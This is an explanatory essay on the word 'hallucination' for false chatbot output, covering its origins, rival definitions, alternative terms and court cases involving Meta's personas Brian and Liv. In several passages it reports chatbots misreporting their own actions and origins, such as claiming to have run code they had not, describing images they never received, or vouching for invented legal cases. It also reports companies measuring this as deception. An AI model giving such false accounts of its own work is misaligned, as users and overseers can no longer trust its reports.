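The approving sense came from work on fingerprints. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Eric Mjolsness (1986) aimed to clean up prints so that a computer could match them. Matching depends on the points where ridges branch or end. A full print has 50 to 150 of these, and about twelve are enough for a match, but sweat pores and smudges create many false ones.

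Mjolsness planned to remove the noise in two stages. He would first design a network of simple connected units that settled into clean, fingerprint-like stripes when it started from random input. He called this stage "hallucination", and it gave the network the right "vocabulary" of outputs. He would then modify the network so that a real, noisy print made it settle into a similar clean one. He reported in his thesis that he had succeeded with one-dimensional slices of prints but had not produced a satisfactory two-dimensional network.

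Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade (1999), in *Hallucinating Faces*, used the word in a similar way for enlarging small pictures of faces. Their algorithm learned how brightness typically changes across a face seen from the front, then used this to make an image with four to eight times the resolution in each direction, from as few as two or three originals. An eightfold increase means 64 pixels for every one in an original, and three originals supply at most three measurements for those 64, so most of the fine detail has to come from what the algorithm learned about other faces. They wrote that the added pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated".

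The method was meant to add detail, but that doesn't make the detail true. The conference version, Baker and Kanade (2000), gives surveillance pictures as a reason for wanting sharper faces, and an invented detail in such a picture could point to the wrong person. Whether the process is useful or harmful therefore depends on whether someone wants a plausible face or an accurate one.

The term may be older still. According to Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"*, it first came into wider use in the 1970s, in models of biological neurons, where it related to altered perception and dreaming.

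### From invented links to false statements

Andrej Karpathy used the word for generated text in a popular 2015 blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. He had trained a small language model on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia to predict one character at a time. It produced a plausible Yahoo web address that did not exist, and he wrote that "the model just hallucinated it". He also captioned fake mathematics from a model trained on a geometry textbook as "hallucinated algebraic geometry".

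Karpathy was amused by these inventions and impressed that the model had learned what a web address looks like. In the same post, he described training a model on 8,000 baby names. About 90% of the names it produced were not in the list, and he presented them as possible inspiration for a novelist. The same kind of prediction produced the invented names and the invented address, but a web address is supposed to lead to an existing page.

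Researchers in machine translation used the word for a serious fault. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". They found that a simple search could easily produce such translations, and worried about their effect on users' trust. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, classed hallucinations as extreme translation faults. They distinguished detached output, which is unconnected to the original, from oscillatory output, which repeats itself.

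In translation, a hallucination is output that is unfaithful to the source, even if it is true. If a French sentence about the weather is translated as "Paris is the capital of France", the result is a hallucination. An accurate translation is not a hallucination, even when the source sentence is false. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), at Meta, built a detector that estimates how much the source text contributed to a translation and treats a low share as a sign of possible hallucination, without checking any facts about the world.

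This sense doesn't fit a question like "Who made you?", because there is usually no source document to compare the answer with. Chatbot developers needed a definition based on whether a statement is true. In July 2021, Meta released BlenderBot 2, a chatbot that could search the internet, and warned that it could hallucinate, which Meta explained as making "confident statements that are not true".

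Meta gave a similar warning with Galactica, a language model for scientific writing that it released on 15 November 2022. The model's output came with a notice that language models "are prone to hallucinate text". In one case, Galactica cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to a real researcher in the right field. Meta withdrew the public version after two days, after complaints about offensive and inaccurate output. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month.

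The word then spread quickly into general news. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that AI researchers call a chatbot's untruths "hallucination". By May, a reader had written to the language blog Grammarphobia to object that the chatbot was lying, not hallucinating. The blog's reply, *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023), said that no standard dictionary had yet recorded the new meaning. The Cambridge Dictionary added it later that year.

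Grammarphobia also found that the reader's distinction had not always existed. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, "hallucinate" could mean to be mistaken or to be deceived, and English dictionaries of 1604 and 1623 defined it as "to deceive". The sense of seeing or hearing things that aren't there came later, with the noun first recorded in 1646. Nobody has shown that computer scientists knew the older senses. Tait's and Mjolsness's wording suggests that they had the modern one in mind, since both described a system seeing something that was not in its input.

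Pearson found that researchers had coined the term "hallucination" several times, decades before anyone was selling chatbots, and that Tait had used it to criticise a program. He had been looking for evidence that the industry invented the word to make its products' errors sound more interesting, an idea he admits he found satisfying. Companies may still have kept the word because it suited them. We can't tell from its origin whether they did, or whether it is a good name for these errors.

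### What each definition counts

*AI Hallucinations* (2024), a systematic review of how researchers use the term, found that their definitions vary and sometimes contradict each other. Companies' definitions vary too, and OpenAI alone has used several.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described hallucination as producing content that is nonsensical, or untruthful in relation to certain sources, a sense close to the one used in translation. The report distinguished between a model adding information that is not in a text it has been told to rely on and a model confidently giving false information about the world without reference to any text. In May 2023, OpenAI also described hallucinations as a model's logical mistakes and its tendency "to invent facts in moments of uncertainty".

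In a summary published through OpenAI in September 2025, Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" in three ways on a single page. They first define hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", then call them "plausible but false statements". When comparing two models on SimpleQA, they call the error rate the "rate of hallucination".

These would give different counts. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I'm not sure, but I think the team had twelve members," and the team had nine. The answer is false and plausible, so it fits the second version. It probably doesn't fit the first, because the chatbot didn't state it confidently. It counts toward the error rate if the examiner marks it as a wrong answer rather than an abstention. OpenAI's error rates for the two models therefore give the share of wrong answers, whether or not the models stated them confidently.

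Other organisations use the word differently. Google Cloud defines AI hallucinations as incorrect or misleading results, with no mention of confidence. Anthropic's guide for developers applies the term to text that is factually incorrect or inconsistent with the context given to the model, which combines the two older senses.

In its voluntary 2024 guidance on managing risks from generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" for false content that a system states confidently, and notes that people commonly call this hallucination or fabrication. The term also covers output that departs from the input or contradicts something the system produced earlier in the same exchange. NIST avoids the common terms because they can lead people to attribute human characteristics to software, although "confabulation" is also borrowed from descriptions of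 people.

The table applies these definitions to two borderline cases. The judgements are an interpretation of each organisation's wording.

| Definition | A wrong answer that the chatbot says is only a guess | A true statement that contradicts a document the chatbot was told to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2021: confident and untrue | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2025: confident and untrue | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2025: error rate | Yes, if marked as an answer | No, if the test asks for the true answer |
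| Google: incorrect or misleading | Yes | Probably not |
| Anthropic: incorrect, or inconsistent with the context | Yes | Yes |
| NIST: confident and false, or departing from the input | Probably not | Yes |

The second case matters for chatbots with a persona, because the system prompt is also a text the model is told to follow. If Meta's instructions said that Brian was born in Harlem in 1938, the chatbot's claim to have been born there was faithful to its source but false. It would not be a hallucination under a definition based only on faithfulness, but Meta's system card listed "claiming to be a real person" as an example of one.

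NIST's definition includes contradictions, which makes it useful for self-reports as well. Outsiders can't check how many people worked on Liv, but they can see when answers about the team conflict. NIST also warns that a system may confabulate the reasoning or citations it offers for an answer, which covers many of the explanations users get when they ask a chatbot why it said something.

### How companies have explained false self-reports

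On the day Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, Kate Crawford, a researcher who studies AI's effects on society, asked Bard where its training data came from and posted its answer on Twitter. The answer listed Gmail among the sources, which, if true, would have meant that Google had trained a public chatbot on people's private email.

Google replied to Crawford that Bard was an early experiment and would make mistakes, and that it was not trained on Gmail data. Google had a strong interest in denying the claim, and outsiders could not inspect the training data. But its denial is more credible than Bard's answer, mainly because Google had records to consult and Bard, as far as anyone knows, did not.

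A month earlier, Microsoft had to explain much stranger output from the chatbot in its Bing search engine. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote about wanting to be free, and said it loved him. Microsoft wrote in a blog post that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or produce replies in a tone its designers hadn't intended. It said that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages.

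Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the further a user teases the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. He was using the word for a whole conversation moving away from its usual subject matter, not for a single false statement. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. The limit is a sensible precaution if earlier replies shape later ones, as later research suggests, but it doesn't make the first five answers any more accurate.

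The bluntest statement came from Elon Musk in August 2025, after Grok gave conflicting reasons for its suspension from X. He posted that the suspension was a "dumb error" and that Grok didn't actually know why it had happened. Musk went further than Google and Microsoft, which had described a product that makes mistakes, by saying that the chatbot lacked the information users were asking for.

Meta, by contrast, did not publicly explain the stories that Brian and Liv told about their creators.

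### When developers call it deception

Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and known risks. The card for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reports hallucination and deception separately. Its hallucination tests count factual errors in a model's answers. The card uses "deception" for replies that misrepresent the model's internal reasoning or actions, such as claiming to have run a program it had not run.

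By OpenAI's count, 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses in a sample of typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, down from 4.8% for the older o3. In another test, when OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing pictures 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

A confident description of a missing picture could count as either hallucination or deception. It is a "plausible but false" statement, which is how OpenAI defined hallucination a month later, but it is classed as deception because it implies that the model looked at something it never received. The distinction seems to depend on subject matter, with false statements about the world classed as hallucination and false statements about what the model did, saw or reasoned classed as deception.

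That puts many false self-reports in the second category, and it makes "deception" a weaker claim than it sounds. OpenAI's definition does not require the model to believe its reply is false or to be trying to achieve anything by it. Brian's explanation that it wanted to convey "diversity and representation" could count as deceptive if it misdescribed how the program had produced the earlier answer, even if the program had no aim. Researchers such as Ren and colleagues require more before they call a statement a lie. When a company reports that it has measured "deception", it therefore may not mean that the model set out to mislead anyone, depending on which definition the company used.

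### How reporters describe the answers

Morrow's article on Grandpa Brian uses both "lie" and "hallucinate". Morrow writes that Meta's accounts would "even lie in chats with humans" and that Brian "was lying about most things", and explains "hallucinate" as a term that "AI proponents use when their creations go wildly off-script".

That explanation is a fair warning that people with something to promote use the word, but it is incomplete because critics of the technology use it too. Tait, for example, used it to criticize a program. "Wildly off-script" is also misleading, because most hallucinations look like ordinary answers. A nonprofit called "Seniors Share Wisdom," for example, was convincing because it was so unremarkable.

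In August 2023, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, advised journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics, including gendered pronouns. Nicole Meir announced this advice and ten new stylebook entries in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. Garance Burke, the AP investigative reporter who wrote the guidance, told the Reuters Institute that she had tried to put complicated statistical ideas into terms reporters could understand.

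According to a copy of the entries in its *AI* guide, the Associated Press allows writers to use "hallucination" but asks them to describe it as a problem with technology "that produces falsehoods or inaccurate or illogical information". Some people in the field, the entry notes, prefer "confabulation", or simpler terms that don't invite comparison with mental illness. AP's description is broader than most companies' definitions, since it includes illogical output and doesn't require the output to sound confident.

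Morrow's article shows how hard AP's rules are to follow when a chatbot has a name and a biography, though CNN is not bound by them. She mostly calls Brian "it", but also writes of "his creators" and asks when "he" first got on Instagram. AP has kept expanding its advice as new terms arrive. Chris Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the May 2026 edition adds entries on AI agents, "AI slop" and "vibe coding".

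Verbs probably mislead readers more than pronouns do. Morrow wrote that the nonprofit does not exist, "which Brian later confirmed", and that Brian "didn't take long to crack" on the race of its developers. A source has to know something to confirm it, and nothing suggests that the chatbot did. "Brian withdrew the claim when challenged" would have described the same event without implying that the chatbot knew the truth.

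The Wall Street Journal went further in July 2025, in a story about a man who had developed delusions while talking to ChatGPT. The headline said that ChatGPT "admitted" it had made them worse. His mother had asked the chatbot to "self-report what went wrong", which assumed that something had, and it produced a fluent account of its own failures. The saved conversations were the real evidence, because they showed what the chatbot had written to her son and when. ChatGPT might have written a similar "admission" about a harmless conversation if a user had asked in the same way.

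### Checking a chatbot's claims about itself

In its 2023 standards, AP tells its staff to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as unvetted source material, and to apply AP's usual sourcing rules before publishing it. This rule would prevent most of these problems. Poynter (2023), which covers journalism, reported that AP stresses human editing in the guidelines and warns that the technology tends to "hallucinate". AP wrote the rule for journalists who use AI in their work, but it applies equally well when a reporter interviews a chatbot.

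The reporters who questioned Meta's characters did some of this checking. They looked into the nonprofit and the developer Liv had named, and reported that Meta had not confirmed either character's story, so readers could see how much depended on the chatbot's word alone. Morrow also warned that Brian was "hardly a reliable narrator".

That warning comes near the end of her article, after several paragraphs of Brian's remarks about Meta's motives. By then readers have already seen "emotional manipulation" and "golden goose" quoted, presented like an interview with an insider. Quoting the remarks was reasonable because the news was what the chatbot wrote to a user. The remarks are evidence of how Meta's product behaved, and the article would have been clearer if it had labelled them that way from the start.

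Morrow wrote that she wasn't sure when Meta had introduced the accounts, so she asked Brian. The launch date was the easiest claim to check, because Meta's 2023 announcement was still on the company's website.

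## Is "hallucination" the right word, and who answers for the falsehood?

Morrow called Brian's answers both lies and hallucinations. The two words imply different things about the program, and some critics say they also lead readers to blame different people. Many of these critics would drop both words, though they disagree about what to use instead.

### The case for "hallucination"

The main argument for "hallucination" over "lie" is that it assumes less about the model. Morrow could show that the story about the nonprofit was false, but no one can tell from the transcript what the model believed or intended.

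The word is also well established, and researchers have kept using it despite their doubts. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning disliked the term and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus preferred "confabulation". The paper still uses "hallucination", and introduces a Hallucination Vulnerability Index that ranks models by how prone they are to hallucinate. *New sources of inaccuracy* treats AI hallucinations as a category of inaccuracy that needs its own study. Its examples include OpenAI's transcription system Whisper, which inserted invented content into records of medical conversations.

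Engineers can also measure hallucinations by counting a model's false answers before and after a change. To count lies, they would first need a way to find out what the model believes. This gives the word "hallucination" a modest advantage. But organisations define it differently, so their rates often can't be compared, and "share of wrong answers" would work just as well for engineers.

"Hallucination" can mislead if people treat it as an explanation. A user would probably use the word even for the references that Cooney and colleagues trained a model to invent on purpose. It suits a false answer whose cause is unknown, as long as nobody takes it to imply an innocent cause.

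### Objections to the word

A person who hallucinates sees or hears something that isn't there. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* uses Macbeth's vision of a dagger to show how poorly that description fits a chatbot. Von Csefalvay, in *Just noise in the neurons*, treats hallucination as an abnormal conscious experience and considers it a category error to apply the term to AI. Brian's program, for example, wasn't perceiving anything when it named "Seniors Share Wisdom".

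One reply is that words take on technical meanings, as "virus" did in computing. The comparison with perception fit the program that Tait criticised, which misread its input, better than it fits a chatbot answering "Who made you?" But few readers will conclude from the word "hallucination" that the chatbot saw something, so this objection shows more that the metaphor is poor than that it does harm.

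A more serious complaint is that the word implies that a machine has a mind. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) that such terms encourage people to attribute human thinking to systems that complete statistical patterns. The statistician Gary Smith objects that the models don't understand what words mean. *Concern around saying AI hallucinates*, a commentary from the United Nations University, warns that the picture of a flawed, human-like mind feeds both hype and fear in public debate and draws attention away from the system's data and design.

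This objection applies to most of the other candidates too. A lie requires a belief and an intention, and "confabulation" comes from descriptions of patients with memory loss. Even "guess", which Kalai and colleagues use in their statistical account, is a mental word in ordinary speech, although their mathematics doesn't assume a mind. Avoiding all mental vocabulary means giving up many convenient words and probably writing longer sentences.

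Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher, is often quoted as calling the fashion for the word "appalling". The remark comes from Kang and Shaw's *tl;dr* (2024), in which they complain that the word "spins actual errors as somehow being idiosyncratic quirks of the system". In software engineering, a program that returns a wrong result has a fault. Its makers are expected to find the fault, fix it or warn people about it, but calling the error a quirk creates no such expectation.

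Glassner argues in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always* that the word implies a chatbot normally reports reality and occasionally slips, although the same process produces all of its output. Pearson calls this the word's "exculpatory function", because people who use it admit to errors while suggesting that the rest of the output is generally accurate. He wants to revive the sense from image processing, in which everything the program adds is hallucinated, whether or not it is right.

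Glassner and Pearson are right that true and false answers come from the same kind of prediction, but the two can still differ in other ways. Research on abstention found that models' internal activity partly separates questions they can answer from questions they can't. Users also need a word for false answers specifically, and a term that covers all answers can't serve that purpose.

Whether hallucinations are the exception depends on the model and the question. When a chatbot names the people who developed it, for example, the names would usually be wrong. Kang and Shaw's complaint therefore applies most to a company that mentions hallucinations as an occasional oddity, and least to an engineer who reports a hallucination rate, since that is just a fault rate.

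The objection with the largest practical consequences is about responsibility. Susanne Förster and Yarden Skop (2025), in *Between fact and fairy*, claim that technology companies use the metaphor to make models seem human and to deflect responsibility for false output. UNU says the word "lets developers and companies off the hook" by shifting blame to a system that can't bear any. Glassner adds that companies that sell chatbots have a financial motive to use the word, because it helps protect their income.

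The word can arguably also weaken a company's defense, because a company that publishes a warning about hallucinations acknowledges in writing that its product confidently states falsehoods. Meta published such a warning in 2023, so it could hardly claim later that Brian's inventions were unforeseeable. Court decisions provide some evidence on whether the word protects companies in practice.

### What "bullshit" would claim

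The best-known alternative is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit* as speech produced with indifference to truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter cares only about what a statement does for them, and may say something true by chance.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), argue that "bullshit" describes chatbots better than "lying" or "hallucinating", because the programs can't be concerned with truth and developers designed them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. *The Polite Liar* (2025) finds that "bullshit" has become something like a technical label in the journal *AI & Society*, where Sparrow and Flenady apply it to all text from generative AI. Computing researchers also use the word. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024)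 asked three OpenAI models for the standard academic references on one topic and got plausible but false ones. It calls these references bullshit because the models have "no algorithm for truth".

Frankfurt's definition of bullshit requires more than indifference to the truth. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but "does necessarily attempt to deceive us about ... his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. An attempt requires an intention, so calling Brian a bullshitter in Frankfurt's strict sense is a stronger claim than saying Brian hallucinated.

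Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, while hard bullshit also includes an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's purpose. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind but more cautious about the hard kind. In wording they confirmed in *Correction* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024), they "are not confident" that chatbots have any intentions at all.

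The main evidence against "bullshit" is that models often carry internal signals of whether a statement is true. These signals alone don't refute Hicks and colleagues, since a human bullshitter may also know the truth and ignore it. A model is not simply indifferent to truth if the signals help determine what it writes. An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to showing this, because researchers changed whether the model answered or declined by altering features for known and unknown answers. However, the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to whether it has an answer, which is related to whether the answer is true but not the same thing.

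Indifference could also be a matter of degree. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a Bullshit Index to measure it:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement being true and whether it asserts that statement. If a model asserts what it believes and denies what it doesn't, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A model that consistently lies, asserting the opposite of what it believes, has an r close to −1, but its index is also close to 0 because its claims still depend on its beliefs. An index near 1 means the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs.

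In the paper's tests, post-training on human ratings raised the index. If training can make the same model more indifferent, then indifference isn't a fixed property of every program that predicts text. But measuring it requires finding out what a model believes, which is hard for the same reasons that lies are hard to detect.

"Bullshit" suits some self-reports much better than others. When a model names the company that made it, its reply depends on identity training, which has usually given it the right answer. The model probably had no information about the truth to guide it when Brian described 100 interviews with retirees. "Bullshit" fits that second case well, although "it had nothing to go on" describes the same situation without suggesting an attitude toward the truth.

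### Other replacements

Several writers prefer "confabulation". According to Wikipedia's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, the technology reporter Benj Edwards considers some metaphor necessary and chose this one for its sense of "creative gap-filling". ZDNET's *Stop saying AI 'hallucinates'* argues that the word fits because chatbots produce assertions, and a confabulation is an assertion that conflicts with the facts, while a hallucination is a conscious sensory experience. Von Csefalvay thinks "confabulation" is "just as bad", because people use it loosely to mean lying and doctors use it for a disorder of the mind.

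"Confabulation" describes Brian's nonprofit well if a gap in information caused the answer. It fits less well when a model says "I am ChatGPT" because it learned that sentence from somebody else's conversations, since the model is then repeating something rather than filling a gap.

Reporters use "confabulated" and "hallucinated" interchangeably. One Axios article from May 2026 describes "confabulated or misattributed quotes" in a book, then reports that Edwards had been fired for publishing "AI-hallucinated quotes". The change of word doesn't indicate that the errors had different causes. It also didn't change who answered for them, since Edwards lost his job over quotes that a program had invented.

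"Fabrication" is plainer, and it keeps the focus on a product that somebody made. But it can mean faking as well as manufacturing, and many readers will think of fraud first. UNU's version, "data-driven fabrication", partly avoids the suggestion of fraud by pointing to the training data.

Anna Mills and Nate Angell propose the term "mirage", which they discussed on The Tech Humanist Show (2025). A mirage is caused by light bending in hot air, not by a disordered mind. Similarly, they argue, false answers result predictably from the training data and the rules built into the system. The term reminds users that they supply part of the interpretation. This is also its weakness, because nobody is responsible for a mirage except perhaps the traveller who trusts it, so critics who object that "hallucination" excuses companies have even more reason to object to "mirage".

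The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie have made the most thorough attempt to avoid human comparisons. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they reject the usual metaphors and also the statements that a chatbot "makes up" facts or makes "mistakes". In June 2026 they followed this with a guide to alternative wording in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, suggesting "undesirable output".

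That phrase implies nothing about a mind, but it also omits the most important fact about the answer, that it was false. Output can be undesirable because it is rude, dangerous or too long, and whether it is undesirable depends on who is judging. Brian's remark that Meta wanted advertising revenue was surely undesirable to Meta, but it may have been true.

The table compares the terms as descriptions of the nonprofit story.

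| Term | What it claims | Problem in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The model believed the story was false and meant Morrow to believe it. | The transcript supports neither part. |
| Hallucination | The story was false and the chatbot stated it confidently. | In ordinary use, it suggests a false perception. |
| Confabulation | The model filled a gap in its information, without evidence of intent to deceive. | Meta might have written the story. |
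| Bullshit | The truth of the story played no part in producing it. | Frankfurt's strict sense also requires an attempt to deceive. |
| Fabrication | Someone or something invented the story. | It can suggest fraud. |
| Mirage | The system predictably produced something that looked real. | It directs attention to the reader's error. |
| Undesirable output | Someone did not want this answer. | It doesn't say that the answer was false. |

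Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting", the three most popular metaphors for these mistakes. They use conceptual metaphor theory, which studies how people understand one subject in terms of another they know better. All three metaphors apply ideas about human minds to a program that detects probable patterns in text. Pantsar and Fabry argue that none of them helps people understand why the program gets facts wrong, and they ask those who use such metaphors to justify them.

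This is a reasonable demand, and "hallucination" meets it only in part. Readers learn from the word that an answer is false and may sound convincing, which is a useful warning, but they learn nothing about missing facts, scoring or leading questions. Pantsar and Fabry prefer "mistakes", but Bender and Inie reject that word, presumably because it suggests that somebody was trying to get the answer right. There may be no word that every critic would accept.

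A single false answer needs no special term. "The chatbot named a nonprofit that does not exist" tells the reader exactly what went wrong. A general term is still useful for research and warnings, and "hallucination" is adequate there if the writer explains what it covers. It is a better default than "lie", which writers should use only when they have evidence about belief and intention.

### Three questions about Brian and Liv

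People arguing about the word tend to mix up three questions that can have different answers: whether the model deceived anyone, whether the company did, and whether the company was careless.

There is no good evidence that the model behind Brian or Liv deceived its users in the sense of aiming to give them false beliefs. But outsiders can't rule it out without Meta's instructions or a record of the model's activity.

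A company can deceive people through a program that has no intentions, just as it can through a leaflet. Meta gave its characters invented lives, but it had announced this publicly and labelled Liv's profile as an AI. A user who knows that a character is artificial can enjoy its invented childhood as fiction.

The comparison with a novel fails when the user asks about the real world, as Morrow did when she asked who had created Brian, the fictional grandfather. The reply made claims about Meta's research and staff, and the label on a profile doesn't tell a user whether such claims are part of the story. If Meta's instructions supplied the nonprofit, or told the character to keep up its story even when users asked about its makers, there would be a good case that the company deceived them. If the model invented the nonprofit, Meta's design still made the falsehood possible, but the evidence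 that Meta intended to deceive users is much weaker.

People who called Liv "digital blackface" objected to a company writing and operating a Black woman's persona. That objection would remain even if all of Liv's answers about the development team had been accurate.

The public record supports a charge of carelessness better than either charge of deception. Meta knew that its models hallucinated, yet it let people keep chatting with the profiles long after the profiles had stopped posting. Meta could easily have instructed the chatbots to say that Meta built the character and that they had no information about the team. In Chen's 2026 experiments, a single instruction stopped models from inventing personal details.

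Some points count in Meta's favor. Chen tested other models, and the ones available in 2023 may have followed such an instruction less reliably. Meta had also published warnings, and it may have run tests that outsiders haven't seen. In law, negligence normally requires harm as well as a failure to take reasonable care, and it is hard to say what harm Morrow suffered by hearing about a fictitious nonprofit.

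Calling the whole episode a hallucination partly answers the question about the model but leaves out the two about Meta. Calling it a lie has a similar effect because it blames the chatbot. The same confusion is easy to find elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* describes a Grok post, written after a user asked for a "heartfelt apology", that expressed deep regret for generating a sexualised image of two young girls in December 2025 and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. Someone looking for xAI's response apparently took the post for a fuller statement from the company. But the post couldn't commit xAI to a review, and it made the program look like the party that owed an apology.

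### What courts have decided

If the vocabulary protects companies, it ought to help them when they are sued. The clearest attempt to blame the chatbot came in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a civil tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Before the tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

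The wrong answer that many accounts call a hallucination might have come from a badly written script. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether the answer was a hallucination, because it held the company responsible for what appeared on its website, which the customer had relied on.

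OpenAI won the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun rights organisation had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the organisation. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters, and he sued OpenAI.

In May 2025, Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be inaccurate and had not believed the claim. Walters had not shown any damages, or that OpenAI was negligent or acted with "actual malice", which in American defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

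This decision gives the critics a little support, because the order used the word "hallucination" when discussing OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors and its warnings to users, both of which helped the company. But the outcome depended on OpenAI's precautions, its warnings not to rely on the output, and the lack of harm. A warning about "false statements" would have served equally well.

The two decisions are compatible. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money, while the journalist in the Walters case checked ChatGPT's answer and didn't publish it. The cases also come from different countries and areas of law, so they don't establish a general rule about chatbots.

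Lawyers who rely on chatbots have fared worse than OpenAI did. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed six precedents that ChatGPT had invented. He said that ChatGPT had kept generating assurances that the cases were real, which were false reports about its own output, even after others discovered that the cases didn't exist. In June 2023, the judge fined him and a colleague $5,000 for acting in bad faith. A database called "AI Hallucination Cases", which the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025, listed more than 1,300 instances within a year. Calling these errors "hallucinations" hasn't stopped judges from holding people responsible for them, although in these cases those people are the users rather than the developer.

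*Garcia v. Character Technologies* dealt more directly with personas. A mother in Florida sued the maker of a companion chatbot after the death of her teenage son. She claimed, among other things, that the company had misled users with characters that presented themselves as real people. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including that claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was deceptive. The dispute was about how the company had built and presented the product, and the term used for individual false sentences didn't matter.

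### Rules on chatbots that pass as human

Legislators have mostly dealt with the false belief that the user is talking to a person. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement for systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious that the systems are AI.

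None of these duties uses the word "hallucination", and they would do little about Brian or Liv, because Morrow and Attiah both knew they were talking to an AI. A disclosure rule requires chatbots to be identified as AI, but it doesn't require their answers about their staff, training or purpose to be true, so a chatbot could display the required notice and then describe 100 interviews that never took place.

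In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they run companion chatbots and how they develop and approve characters. The agency was requesting information and made no finding of fault. An answer could cover what the company had told the character to say, which is missing in Brian's case.

Wording may matter more in legislation than in the court cases so far. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that some legal texts describe tools as if they "make" consequential decisions, and warns that such language can blur who is responsible. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot failed, so human-like language doesn't automatically shift liability. But a judge has less freedom when a statute itself describes the software as the one that acts, which is a reason to draft statutes carefully.

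### Does the label change whom readers blame?

Förster and Skop's claim also applies beyond the courts. Even if the word "hallucination" doesn't protect a company in court, it could make customers more forgiving. Most writers who discuss the terms assume that the choice affects readers, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether "hallucination" changes how much people trust a chatbot or blame its maker, compared with "false statement", "lie" or any of the proposed replacements.

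The closest evidence is a 2024 survey experiment by Inie, Bender and two colleagues on human-like descriptions of AI products in general. They showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious systems, some with human-like wording and some without, and asked which systems they would trust. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording alone.

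That result counts against the simplest version of the worry, and it comes from researchers who strongly oppose human-like language. But the study tested descriptions of working products, not reports of errors, and it measured trust, not blame. An article saying that a chatbot "hallucinated" could lead readers to hold its maker less responsible without making them trust the chatbot more.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could give people the same account of Brian's answers, change only the word for them, and ask how much responsibility belongs to the chatbot, to Meta and to the user who believed it. They would also need a version that just states that the answers were false, because comparing only "hallucination" with "lie" could not show which word had changed people's opinions.
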